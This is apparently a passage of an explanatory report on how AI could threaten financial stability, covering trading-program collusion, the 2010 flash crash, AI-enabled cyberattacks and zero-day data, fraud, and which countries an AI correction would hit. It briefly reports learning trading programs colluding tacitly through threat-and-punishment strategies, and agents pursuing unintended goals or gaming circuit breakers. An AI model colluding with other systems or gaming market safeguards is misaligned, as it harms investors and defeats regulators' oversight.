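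If such traders compete, each one trades heavily, the price quickly reflects what they know, and their profits shrink. If they all hold back, the price moves less and they earn more. The researchers compared the programs' profits with these two extremes:

degree of collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If competition would give a profit of $10 and a perfect cartel $14, programs that earn $13 score 0.75. The programs in the study repeatedly earned more than the competitive profit, in two ways.

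In fairly quiet markets, the programs learned a strategy of threat and punishment. Each traded cautiously as long as the price stayed within a normal range. If the price moved outside that range, which suggested that another program was trading heavily, they all traded heavily for a while. This made it unprofitable for any one program to stop trading cautiously while the others continued.

In noisier markets, the programs colluded by accident. A program that traded heavily and lost a lot because of an unlucky price movement would then avoid heavy trading, and never try it often enough to learn that the loss had been bad luck. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they became too cautious together. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity".

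Collusion of this kind makes prices less informative and assets harder to trade, but it is not a crash. The study is relevant to crashes mainly because programs can learn to change their behaviour together after a price movement, without any agreement that a regulator could find. It is less relevant to language models, which learn mostly from text rather than repeated trades. Real markets also change more than simulated ones, so a program may never get enough practice against the same rivals to learn to cooperate with them.

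### Brunnermeier's argument about traders nobody understands

All of these experiments assume that people can watch AI traders and predict what they will do next. Brunnermeier (2026), an economist at Princeton, questions that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, which he presented in August at Jackson Hole, the US central bank's best-known annual conference.

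Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows more than the other. For example, the seller of a used car may know that the brakes are worn, which the buyer would understand if told. Brunnermeier describes a deeper problem that he calls asymmetric understanding. An AI agent may base its trades on patterns that have no equivalent in human concepts, so it could not explain them even if it disclosed everything. The agent, meanwhile, can learn how people think and respond.

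He draws on two problems from computer science. Engineers can record every calculation inside a model but often cannot use the record to reliably explain a complex decision. They also cannot always be sure that an agent pursues the goals its owners intended. Each problem makes the other worse, because it is hard to check the goals of a system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

Investors would then find it harder to learn from prices. When a bond's price falls, they normally ask what the sellers know. If the sellers are programs acting on patterns that nobody can interpret, the fall may or may not mean that the borrower is in trouble. AI agents could also learn to predict and exploit central banks' decisions.

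Several of Brunnermeier's proposals go against recent trends in finance. He wants to keep some markets separate so that people can still trade if the AI-run part fails. He also wants central banks to follow simpler and stricter rules, disclose less, and use genuine randomness if they want to be unpredictable. They might also have to intervene directly in credit markets and own more assets, which Saphir noted is the opposite of what Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh prefers.

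Brunnermeier calls the argument speculative and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its dangers. Parts of the argument also seem too strong. He writes that people could not interpret an agent's decision rule "even in principle", but also that explainability is a matter of degree. A language model learns from human writing, so its concepts may be closer to ours than those of a program that learns only from profits and losses. Investors also already deal with hedge funds whose methods are secret.

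His argument is more convincing about supervision. Adrian similarly wrote in July that even sophisticated institutions can struggle to explain how an AI strategy behaved under stress, according to Central Banking's *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times*. If a firm cannot explain its own system, a supervisor cannot tell from the firm's account whether the system would react like many others. The supervisor has to test the systems' behaviour instead, but severe crises are too rare to provide many examples.

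### What the 2010 flash crash shows

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent for the day.

According to the US regulators' report on the crash, a large investor had started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program that carried out the order was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would sell about 900 in the next, or about 4,500 if they exchanged 50,000.

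High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This raised trading volume, so the original program sold faster even though there were few new buyers.

Many other automated systems then stopped trading because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. A few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Trading in the futures market had paused for five seconds, and prices there began to recover when it resumed.

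The crash shows that automated markets can run out of buyers in minutes, and that simple safety rules can make this worse if many firms use similar ones. It does not show that AI traders would reason alike, because the main selling program followed a fixed formula, did not learn, and was carrying out one investor's order. The crash also did not set off a banking crisis. Prices recovered quickly because the companies were still worth as much as before, but bad news about the AI industry might reduce what companies are worth.

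The crash of 19 October 1987 is a closer precedent for many investors following one strategy. Many large investors used "portfolio insurance", which meant selling futures as share prices fell. The Dow lost almost 23 percent that day, though economists still disagree about how much of the fall was due to portfolio insurance.

The foreword to the IMF's October 2024 report describes a more recent case, from August 2024, when volatility jumped and many investors with borrowed money had to close positions quickly because they reached their risk limits or received margin calls. The limits helped to protect individual firms but probably made the sell-off worse. Investors already react alike without AI, so the useful comparison is between AI traders and the investors they replace.

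### Would safeguards work?

Exchanges already use circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large fall. In March 2020, US share trading stopped for 15 minutes on each of four days because the S&P 500 had dropped 7 percent. A pause gives people time to check whether the news is real, find cash and decide to buy.

A pause can also encourage selling if traders expect it. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On the fourth trading day, investors who feared being unable to sell rushed to do so after the first pause, and the market shut less than half an hour after it opened. Regulators suspended the system that night.

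Brunnermeier calls circuit breakers and "kill switches", which turn a trading system off, "partly an illusion". He may be right, as China's experience suggests that AI agents could learn to sell just before a pause. Switching the agents off may also remove buyers along with sellers. A pause works best when it breaks a loop between programs, as it did in 2010, and is less useful if every system would still sell 15 minutes later.

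Using varied models deals with the cause more directly. In the table of 100 firms, reducing the correlation from 1 to 0.2 cuts the typical swing from 30 points to 14. But every firm has a good reason to buy the best model available, and no single firm bears the harm of making the whole market more alike. Supervisors would first have to find out which firms rely on the same models. Adrian has called for better information on AI use and on synchronised trading strategies.

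A good test of whether AI trading systems react alike would give many firms' systems the same simulated shock, let them respond to one another's trades, and measure how many sell. A list of the models firms use would not be enough, because different models can make the same mistakes. Brunnermeier wants stress tests to take AI's role in markets into account.

A human fallback requires people who can stop the software, value the assets, find the money to buy them and get permission to take the risk. A bank that has replaced most of its traders with software may have nobody left with the experience to do this. Keeping people in practice costs money every year, and keeping markets separate makes trading more expensive because each market has fewer buyers and sellers. Firms are unlikely to pay for these safeguards by themselves, because much of the benefit in a crash would go to their competitors.

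## How could AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud threaten the financial system?

AI-enabled cyberattacks could threaten the financial system if they shut down many institutions at once or frightened customers into withdrawing their money. Neither has happened on a large scale so far. Fraud costs households far more than cyberattacks have cost banks, but it is less likely to cause a sudden crisis.

### How one attack could affect many institutions

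An attack on one bank mainly harms that bank and its customers, but an attack on technology that many financial firms share, such as cloud services, operating systems or payment networks, can disrupt many of them at once. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. One such attack on a cloud provider in 2023 caused simultaneous outages at 60 US credit unions, according to an IMF article republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group. Credit unions are small, member-owned lenders, so the attack had little effect on the wider system. A similar attack on a provider that serves large banks could do much more damage.

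A payment system failure can also disrupt many institutions at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note from June, cites a fault in the Bank of England's payment system in August 2023 and an outage in the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025. Both were technical failures that engineers fixed quickly, whereas an attacker would try to prolong the disruption.

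A long interruption matters because banks use the money they receive during the day to make their own payments. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $10 billion, and B plans to use that money to pay $9 billion to Bank C. If attackers shut down A's systems and B has only $2 billion to spare, C is $7 billion short, even though all three banks are sound and A has the money.

A central bank can solve this problem by lending B the missing $7 billion. It cannot do much if attackers have changed or destroyed a bank's records, because the bank may not know who owns what until it has rebuilt the records from a clean copy.

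Customers may also withdraw money because they fear their bank is unsafe. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. They were worried about its losses on bonds, not a cyberattack, but the episode showed how fast a run can be when people bank by phone. After a serious attack, customers of other banks that use the same software might withdraw their money before finding out whether their own bank was safe.

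### What the IMF's patching figures measure

Vamvakidis and Wu reported that in more than 70 percent of cases so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. In 2021, the share was less than half that, and providers usually had almost 300 days.

These figures appear to come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Adrian and colleagues used for a chart in their June note. Sergej Epp, the security chief of the software company Sysdig, created the site, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*. For 2021, the site lists a share of 31 percent and an average of 304 days. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* gives a share of 73.2 percent for 2026.

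The site covers flaws that are in the main public catalogue, known as CVE, and that attackers have definitely exploited. For each one, it calculates:

time to exploit = date of first known exploitation − date of public disclosure

The "zero-day rate" is the percentage of these flaws with a result of zero or less, meaning attackers were already using them on the day they became public.

The 73 percent figure is narrower than the IMF's wording suggests. According to ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, the data include only about 1.5 percent of published flaws, because attackers are not known to have exploited most of the others. The 73 percent is therefore about 1 percent of all published flaws.

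The calculation also starts when a flaw becomes public, but the software provider often knows about it earlier. Many providers wait to announce a flaw until they have a fix. In those cases, the figure covers only the time customers had to install the fix and excludes the time the provider had to write it.

The 300-day average is also higher than is typical because attackers first exploited a few flaws years later. The median for 2021 was 68 days.

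| Year of the flaw | Exploited flaws | Zero-day rate | Number of zero-days | Average time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 486 | 31% | 151 | 304 days | 68 days |
| 2023 | 505 | 42% | 212 | 127 days | 5 days |
| 2025 | 483 | 54% | 261 | 21 days | 0 days |
| 2026, up to May | 44 | 68% | 30 | 2 days | 0 days |

(The number of zero-days is the number of flaws multiplied by the rate.)

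The zero-day rate, the share of exploited flaws that were attacked by the day of disclosure, looks too high for recent years because some of those years' flaws have yet to be exploited. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 100 of the flaws published each year, with 40 exploited by the day of disclosure, 20 in the next three months and 40 later. After three months, the zero-day rate is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Several years later, when all 100 have been exploited, it is 40 percent, even though attackers' behaviour has not changed.

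The number of zero-days avoids most of this distortion. It rose by about 73 percent between 2021 and 2025, a large increase but much less dramatic than the fall in the average time from 304 days to 21. Researchers now look harder for attacks, which may explain part of the increase. The US government's list of exploited flaws, one of the site's main sources, started only in November 2021.

The dates are another weakness, as Jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock*. A flaw can enter the public catalogue long after people first discussed it. If attackers exploited it in between, it looks like a zero-day even though defenders had been warned. For 2024, the site counted 320 zero-days, while VulnDB, a commercial database that Jericho works on, counted 89. Jericho has an interest in promoting VulnDB, but the objection about dates is sound.

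Attackers are probably exploiting new flaws faster, but the exact percentages are unreliable. The figures also provide little evidence about the effect of the newest AI models, because most of the increase came before 2026.

### How AI changes the balance between attack and defence

Adrian and colleagues worry more about the scale of attacks than about new kinds of attack. AI can help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, more often and in more places at once. Work that used to require rare skills and weeks of effort becomes easier, so more people can attempt it.

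Speed matters because institutions do not all install a fix on the same day. A bank has to test a fix first, since a faulty update can stop payments just as an attack can. If the same percentage of the remaining institutions install it each day, the number still exposed is:

exposed institutions = total × (1 − daily share)^days

Suppose 1,000 institutions use a program with a newly disclosed flaw.

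| Days before attackers exploit the flaw | Still exposed if 10% of the rest install the fix each day | Still exposed if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 700 |
| 10 | 349 | 28 |
| 30 | 42 | Fewer than 1 |

If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a disclosed flaw from 30 days to 10, the number of exposed institutions rises from 42 to 349. Defenders can more than offset this if AI also helps them install fixes three times as fast. But faster installation does nothing against attackers who strike before disclosure and helps only a little against those who need just a day after it.

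Attackers also move through networks faster than before. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they entered to others, down from 48 minutes in 2024. A bank may respond too slowly if it relies on a person to read an alert, call a colleague and agree on what to do.

Defenders have some advantages. They can use AI to find and remove flaws in their own code before they release it, which protects every customer at once. AI can also pick out unusual behaviour among millions of ordinary events. In the long run, widely used software could become safer. The period before that is dangerous because AI finds old flaws faster than people can fix them.

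Small institutions may struggle for longer because they have fewer security staff and often depend on small suppliers that are slow to provide fixes. They may also be the last to get the best defensive tools.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The company let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software through Project Glasswing, a programme with 12 founding partners and $100 million in usage credits.

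Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help. These abilities came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than specific training, so other developers could produce a similar model without intending to.

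The announcement came a week before the IMF's spring meetings, where fears about Anthropic's models dominated conversations, according to Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026). Adrian advised regulators to "stay at the frontier" of the threats and act early.

In May, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) explained why Mythos mattered for finance. Financial institutions use the same software and suppliers, so a model that finds flaws quickly could expose many institutions at once. The article warned that extreme losses could make it hard for banks to borrow, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt markets.

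The IMF saw two remaining protections. Few people had access to the most capable models, and the specialised software that banks use is harder to attack than open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly as more developers trained powerful models and some of those models leaked.

The first protection changed on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so safety came to depend less on who had access and more on whether those safeguards worked.

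Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A model that is much better at exploiting flaws makes every known but unfixed flaw more dangerous, even if it finds no new ones. Banks with old systems that are hard to update have many such flaws.

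None of this proves that Mythos could bring down a large bank, because a simulated network is simpler than a real one and a bank has staff who watch for intruders and can disconnect systems. Still, the IMF's argument holds if attackers can disrupt a supplier that many banks depend on, even if they can't breach the best-defended banks.

### Reporting and testing

The IMF's May article assumes that some attacks will succeed, so it puts as much weight on limiting damage and recovering quickly as on keeping attackers out. For example, a bank can divide its network into separate parts so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest. Such measures are expensive and, like the safeguards for AI trading, partly benefit other firms, which gives supervisors a reason to require them.

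Vamvakidis and Wu want institutions to report incidents better and test their resilience more. A single bank may see only a strange fault in one program, but if five banks report the same fault within an hour, a supervisor can recognise an attack on shared software and warn everyone else. Banks may hesitate to report because they fear alarming customers, and reports in different formats are hard to compare. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published a common reporting format.

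The European Union has gone further than most jurisdictions in regulating these risks. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to report major incidents to supervisors within 24 hours of discovering them. The largest firms must also let testers try to break into their live systems, normally every three years. EU authorities can directly oversee critical technology suppliers, including the big cloud companies.

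A useful resilience test assumes that the attack has already succeeded. In 2024, the ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond if attackers had damaged the databases of their main systems. Most had plans, but the ECB found room for improvement in how they would recover.

Adrian and colleagues want future exercises to also cover the financial consequences. A typical test measures how many hours a bank needs to restore its systems. A broader test would also examine which payments the bank would miss, how much cash other banks would then need, and whether investors would sell assets to raise cash. It would include several banks and a shared supplier, since a bank that recovers well when tested alone may have to wait if the supplier is helping hundreds of customers.

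On 22 October, central banks were monitoring a global cybersecurity threat, and security agencies were urging organisations to update their systems immediately or take them offline (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). Both options are risky for a payment system, because an untested update may fail and going offline causes the interruption that the attackers might have wanted.

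### Why past attacks have not caused a crisis

Cyberattacks have cost financial firms a lot of money but have not caused a financial crisis. In its April 2024 GFSR, the IMF counted almost $12 billion in direct losses that firms had reported since 2004. The full cost is higher, because many firms do not report losses and the total leaves out lost business. But even several times that amount, spread over twenty years, would be small for the world's banks.

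The same report stated that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic", as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024). IMF staff found that smaller US banks lost some deposits after an attack but found no major run.

A ransomware attack in November 2023 came closer than most to disrupting the financial system. It disabled the US securities business of ICBC, China's largest bank. The business, which helped clients settle Treasury trades, could not complete some trades and temporarily owed BNY Mellon, another bank, $9 billion. ICBC provided the money, other firms took over some of the trades, and the Treasury market kept working.

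The damage stayed limited because the attack disabled only one firm. That firm had a rich parent company, and its clients could go elsewhere. If the attack had disabled ten such firms, clients would have had few alternatives, and several parent companies would have needed cash on the same day.

In 2024 the IMF gave three reasons why the good record might not last: finance was becoming more digital, technologies such as AI were advancing, and geopolitical tensions were rising. Geopolitical tensions matter because a hostile government might want to destroy the banking system, whereas a criminal gang wants a ransom and has little to gain from doing so.

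The IMF's strongest argument is that AI makes simultaneous failures more likely. There have been few of these in the past twenty years, so the record is good evidence that the financial system can survive isolated attacks, but much weaker evidence that it could survive an attack on dozens of institutions at once. The risk is greater during an AI correction, when banks and funds would already be short of cash. The IMF has not estimated how likely such an attack is, and there are too few past cases to do so reliably.

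### Fraud and trust

Cyberattacks usually target computer systems, while much fraud targets people. The World Bank's *The Bangkok Blueprint for Fraud-Resilient Financial Services* (2026), written with the IMF, distinguishes unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal moves money without the customer's consent, from authorised fraud, in which the criminal tricks the customer into sending it. Authorised fraud is increasingly common.

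AI makes deception cheaper and more convincing. Criminals can use it to write personal messages in any language, or to imitate a relative's voice or a manager's face. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. The employee had permission to make the payments, so the bank's systems worked as intended in processing them.

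At a panel in Bangkok on 14 October, Georgieva called cyber fraud a risk to whole economies and said that digital finance depends on trust, according to Posttoday's *ผู้นำองค์กรการเงินโลก ชู Bangkok Blueprint ผนึกกำลังสกัดภัยฉ้อโกงไซเบอร์* (2026). If people stop believing that their money and identity are safe, they may go back to keeping cash under the bed. She said AI and other new technologies were making fraud more widespread and more severe. Her example was an attack in France in which hackers turned up the temperature of shops' refrigerators until the food spoiled, though that is sabotage rather than fraud.

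On the same panel, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, emphasised the role of international organisations and the need to involve technology companies. Banks can't solve the problem alone, because many scams begin on social media or with a phone call. Thailand's finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, noted in ThaiPublica's *ธปท. ผนึก IMF–World Bank Group ผลักดัน ‘Bangkok Blueprint’* (2026) that the criminal, the victim and the account that receives the money may be in three different countries.

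The losses are large but hard to measure. Scam gangs took at least $88 billion from people in Asia and the Pacific in 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, as cited in AsiaOne's *IMF, World Bank launch 'Bangkok Blueprint' to fight cyber fraud* (2026). That is roughly 0.2 percent of the region's output. Full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet.

At the launch of the Blueprint, Ekniti put the worldwide cost at about $1 trillion a year, or 3 percent of GDP, but $1 trillion is a little under 1 percent of world output. The governor of Thailand's central bank, Vitai Ratanakorn, said Asia accounted for 67 percent of global losses in 2024. If that share also held in 2025, the UN figure would imply a world total of about $130 billion. The true total is probably higher, because the UN figure is a minimum and covers only scam gangs, but the gap shows how uncertain the $1 trillion estimate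 is. These totals also include fraud that did not involve AI.

Trust matters to banks because they lend out most of the money that customers deposit. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and makes a profit of $1 billion a year. If criminals steal 0.1 percent of the deposits, or $100 million, and the bank refunds half, the refunds cost it $50 million, or 5 percent of its annual profit. But if the thefts lead customers to withdraw 10 percent of their deposits, the bank has to find $10 billion in cash.

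If those customers move their money to another bank, it stays in the banking system, but if they keep it as cash, banks have less to lend. Customers are more likely to hold cash in countries where many people have only recently started using banks. About 75 percent of adults in emerging markets now have a bank account or digital wallet, up from 40 percent 15 years ago, according to Anshula Kant, the World Bank's chief financial officer. Kant said a single scam can become a crisis for a poor family with no savings.

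Trust also makes payments fast. A shopkeeper hands over goods because the payment shown on the phone is almost certainly real. If fraud makes that less certain, shops and banks have to check more payments, which delays honest customers too. Some delay is worthwhile. The Blueprint encourages firms to build protection into their services from the start, though its 12 considerations for governments and firms are not binding.

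Fraud could threaten the financial system more suddenly if criminals or hostile governments used AI to spread false reports about a bank. Adrian and colleagues warn that this could increase price swings and encourage people to follow the crowd when markets are already under stress. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon pushed US share prices down slightly for a few minutes. The authorities quickly denied it, and prices recovered. A false report that a weak bank had run out of money would be harder to correct, because customers who believed it could withdraw their money and make it true.

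So far, though, there is little evidence that fraud threatens financial stability as a failed payment system would. Its losses are spread across many people over a long time, and people have kept using digital payments despite them. Georgieva's warning is more convincing as an account of slow damage to households and poorer countries' banking systems than as an account of what could trigger the next crisis.

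## Which countries would an AI correction hit hardest?

South Korea and Taiwan would probably lose the most output, because they make much of the AI hardware and a few suppliers dominate their stock markets. Poorer countries that import energy and borrow abroad have fewer links to the AI industry, but a smaller shock could do them more harm because they have less to fall back on. Georgieva said in October that a slowdown in AI "would be felt across the world", according to The Express Tribune's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).

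### How a fall in US shares reaches other countries

Foreign owners of US shares would lose money straight away. They held about $17 trillion of these shares in mid-2024, according to the US Treasury's annual survey, so a 20 percent fall from that level would cost them $3.4 trillion. If the dollar also fell 6 percent, as in the IMF's April scenario, a European shareholder's loss in euros would grow from 20 to 25 percent. If investors instead rushed into dollars and the currency rose 6 percent, the loss would shrink to 15 percent.

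Most of these losses would fall on rich countries. Norway's government fund, for example, is worth several times the country's yearly output and owns large stakes in American technology companies. It could lose a great deal, but it did not buy the shares with borrowed money, so no lender can force it to sell.

Countries that make AI hardware would also lose export income. According to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* found that trade in this hardware had grown relative to the world economy mainly because of higher prices, not higher volumes. Those prices can fall quickly. If a company sells chips for $100 that cost $60 to make, a 20 percent fall in the price halves its profit from $40 to $20, even if it sells the same number.

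Wu told Yicai that a correction could reach emerging markets in two ways. The traditional way is that nervous investors sell risky assets everywhere, so money leaves even countries with little connection to AI and their currencies weaken. The newer way is through the AI industry, because many emerging economies now supply hardware or build data centres. If the boom stalled, some of those data centres might never earn back their cost.

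The IMF's April GFSR found that foreign nonbank investors in emerging markets react more strongly to global risk than local investors do. Recent flows had also favoured bonds over shares and direct investment, such as new factories. A fund can sell bonds in minutes, far faster than a company can sell a factory.

### A trade with few buyers and sellers

AI hardware and related technology products make up more than a tenth of global goods trade, according to IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026), an account of Georgieva's Singapore speech. Seven of the ten leading countries in AI-related trade are in the Asia-Pacific, Kurtenbach reports. China and India are among the seven, but like the United States they import more AI hardware than they export.

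Taiwan and South Korea together supply 62 percent of net trade in AI computing hardware. The United States and China accounted for more than 75 percent of net imports in 2025. If American hyperscalers cut their orders, Taiwan and South Korea would struggle to find other customers as large.

Dan Katz, the IMF's second-in-command, said in November that returns on AI investment may matter more for Asia's growth than US restrictions on chip sales, according to CNA's *Returns on AI investments may matter more for Asia’s growth* (2026). Poor returns could reduce orders from all customers, while the restrictions block some sales to some customers.

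### South Korea and Taiwan

| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2025 | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| IMF growth forecast for 2026 | 3.3% | 10.7% |
| Share of exports in 2025 | Chips: about 24% | Electronics: more than 70% |
| Share of stock market value at the end of 2025 | Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix: about a third | TSMC: about 40% |
| Foreign currency reserves at the end of 2025 | About $430 billion | About $600 billion |

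The export shares overstate the role of AI in 2025 because they include chips and electronics for phones, cars and other products. The two countries may depend on these industries more now than they did then, because AI demand has grown a lot.

South Korea exported about $173 billion of chips in 2025. If that income fell by 30 percent, the country would lose about $52 billion, or nearly 3 percent of its yearly output. (The true loss of output would be somewhat smaller, because chipmakers would also import fewer materials and machines.)

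Taiwan depends even more on this trade. The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to drop to 4.3 percent in 2027, assuming AI demand only moderates. A sudden fall in orders could cause a recession, as it did after the dotcom boom. Taiwan's economy grew by about 6 percent in 2000, then shrank by more than 1 percent in 2001. South Korea, which had a wider range of industries, slowed sharply that year but kept growing.

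Wu described some markets as standing on one leg, AI, and gave South Korea as an extreme example. Seven companies made up a third of the S&P 500 in October 2025, but they sold a range of things, from phones to advertising. In South Korea, two companies made up a similar share of the market, and both depend heavily on memory chips. Bad news about memory chips can therefore move the whole market, as it did in October. Popular leveraged funds make those swings larger.

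Both countries are well placed to avoid a wider crisis, though. They are rich, export more than they import and have large foreign currency reserves. They could lose several years of growth in a correction and still be able to pay for imports and repay foreign lenders.

### Thailand and the exchange rate

Thailand is one of the larger exporters of AI hardware. When journalists at the October GFSR press conference asked what a correction would mean for the country, Wu replied that these exports had helped to offset higher energy costs and produce a current account surplus, meaning that Thailand earns more abroad than it spends there. According to bangkokbiznews, the damage would therefore spread beyond the exporters. A correction could hurt confidence, weaken the baht and lead investors to take money out of the country.

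The IMF advised countries to build up resilience before a shock and then let the exchange rate absorb it. Suppose a Thai company sells a component for $100 when a dollar is worth 30 baht, so it receives 3,000 baht. If the price falls to $90 but the baht weakens to 33.3 to the dollar, the company still receives about 3,000 baht and can pay the same wages.

The weaker baht that provides this protection also makes imports and dollar debts more expensive. At those exchange rates, a $96 barrel of oil goes from 2,880 baht to 3,200. A company that borrowed $10 million but earns baht now owes 333 million baht instead of 300 million. Governments are therefore often tempted to defend their currencies, and Wu acknowledged that they sometimes have to.

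Thailand's history supports the IMF's advice. In 1997, its central bank used up most of its available reserves defending a fixed exchange rate, then had to let the baht fall anyway. That was the start of the Asian financial crisis. The exchange rate absorbs shocks best when companies and the government have little dollar debt, which is one reason to prepare early.

### Poorer countries with little to gain from AI

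In Singapore, Georgieva said that the AI boom was bypassing most countries. Many of them are still suffering from the energy shock. The October Outlook found that energy importers with little connection to the technology industry "face the most difficult configuration", with expensive imports, weak currencies and little extra demand to offset them. Many low-income countries are in this position.

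These countries help explain why the IMF, in a forecast reported by the Associated Press, expects growth in emerging and developing economies to slow from 4.5 percent in 2025 to 3.7 percent in 2026, despite the boom in parts of Asia. It expects the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink as a group.

Vamvakidis and Wu warn that recent shocks have reduced emerging and developing economies' buffers against stress. These buffers include foreign currency reserves, low public debt and room to cut interest rates. At the IMF's average oil price for 2026, a country that imports 30 million barrels a year and has reserves of $4 billion would pay about $830 million more for its oil than in 2025, about a fifth of those reserves.

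Investors have not charged these countries much more for the added risk. The extra yield that a country pays compared with a safer borrower is called its spread:

country's yield = safer borrower's yield + spread

Yields in emerging and developing economies have risen, but their spreads over advanced economies remain fairly narrow. They are mostly paying more because yields have risen everywhere. If a correction made investors more cautious, spreads could widen a lot. The table shows what that would mean for a country that has to replace $5 billion of dollar debt. (The spreads are invented.)

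| | US yield | Spread | Country's yield | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a correction | 5.4% | 2.6% | 8.0% | $400 million |
| Mild correction | 4.4% | 3.1% | 7.5% | $375 million |
| Rush out of risky assets | 4.4% | 5.6% | 10.0% | $500 million |

A mild correction could make borrowing cheaper for a poorer country, because US yields would fall by more than the country's spread over them rose. If investors rushed out of risky assets, the US government would pay less to borrow, but poorer countries would pay much more and some might find no lenders.

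Wu said that emerging markets' fundamentals are much better than they were 20 years ago, with sounder budget rules in many countries and inflation sometimes lower than in advanced economies. That is a good reason to lend at low spreads to the stronger countries, but not to one that is using up its reserves to buy fuel.

The IMF wants these governments to rebuild their buffers while they can still raise money fairly easily. This will be hardest for the countries that need it most, because they have to save more just as their import bills rise.

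A correction could also help countries that import fuel, fertiliser and food. Georgieva thinks AI's demand for energy is pushing up the prices of these goods, so building less AI infrastructure would ease them. But oil is expensive mainly because of the disruption in the Gulf, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and a fall in AI shares would not change that.

A correction would not close the gap between developing economies and richer countries. In August, Georgieva said the risk of falling behind on AI was greatest in developing economies, and that a worse outlook would widen the differences in growth (Xinhua, *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies*, 2026).

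### Would India gain from money leaving AI shares?

In October, the IMF warned that an AI correction could hurt India and pointed to risks to its IT and back-office sector, according to Business Today's *IMF warns AI market correction could hit India* (2026). India is unusual because it has few listed AI companies and exports few chips. The October Outlook attributes India's growth to domestic demand and services, and the IMF expects 7 percent growth in 2026, the fastest of any major economy.

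Indian IT companies write software and run back-office operations for businesses abroad, many of them American. If a correction slowed the US economy, those clients would probably spend less on these services. The sector could also lose business if AI succeeds, because models can already do some of its work.

India is also exposed to the traditional channel Wu described, in which foreign investors sell shares to reduce their risk. If those sales weakened the rupee, energy would become more expensive, because India imports most of its oil. The central bank raised interest rates on 7 October for the first time in more than three years, as the Middle East conflict pushed up inflation. It would find it hard to cut them while the rupee was falling.

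India has few listed AI companies, so its shares missed much of the boom, but their prices also contain less AI optimism to lose. The MSCI India index rose 11 percent from a six-month low in October as investors retreated from AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India to Benefit From Unwinding of AI Trade* (2026). The rise added more than $400 billion in value and almost erased the year's losses. India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, expects the country to benefit from the retreat.

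The banker Uday Kotak said India could attract foreign money if the AI boom lost momentum, according to IANS's *Global AI correction could boost capital flows in Indian markets* (2026). A report described in IANS's *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026) found that doubts about AI spending were already starting to change where investors put their money.

The difference in size makes this plausible. The Magnificent 7 were worth about $20 trillion at the end of 2025. If investors moved half a percent of that into India, they would buy $100 billion of Indian shares, far more than foreigners have bought, net of sales, in any year.

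But most of the value lost in a correction disappears. If those companies' shares fell by 20 percent, their owners would be $4 trillion poorer, and nobody would have an extra $4 trillion to invest in Indian shares. India gains only if investors still want to own shares and decide that Indian ones are a better choice.

Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns* that some investors moved towards Indian IT services companies in October because of US technology companies' rising debt and doubts about returns on AI. The IMF flagged the same kind of companies as being at risk. Both views can be right, because weaker AI might threaten these companies' work less, which helps them as long as their American clients keep spending.

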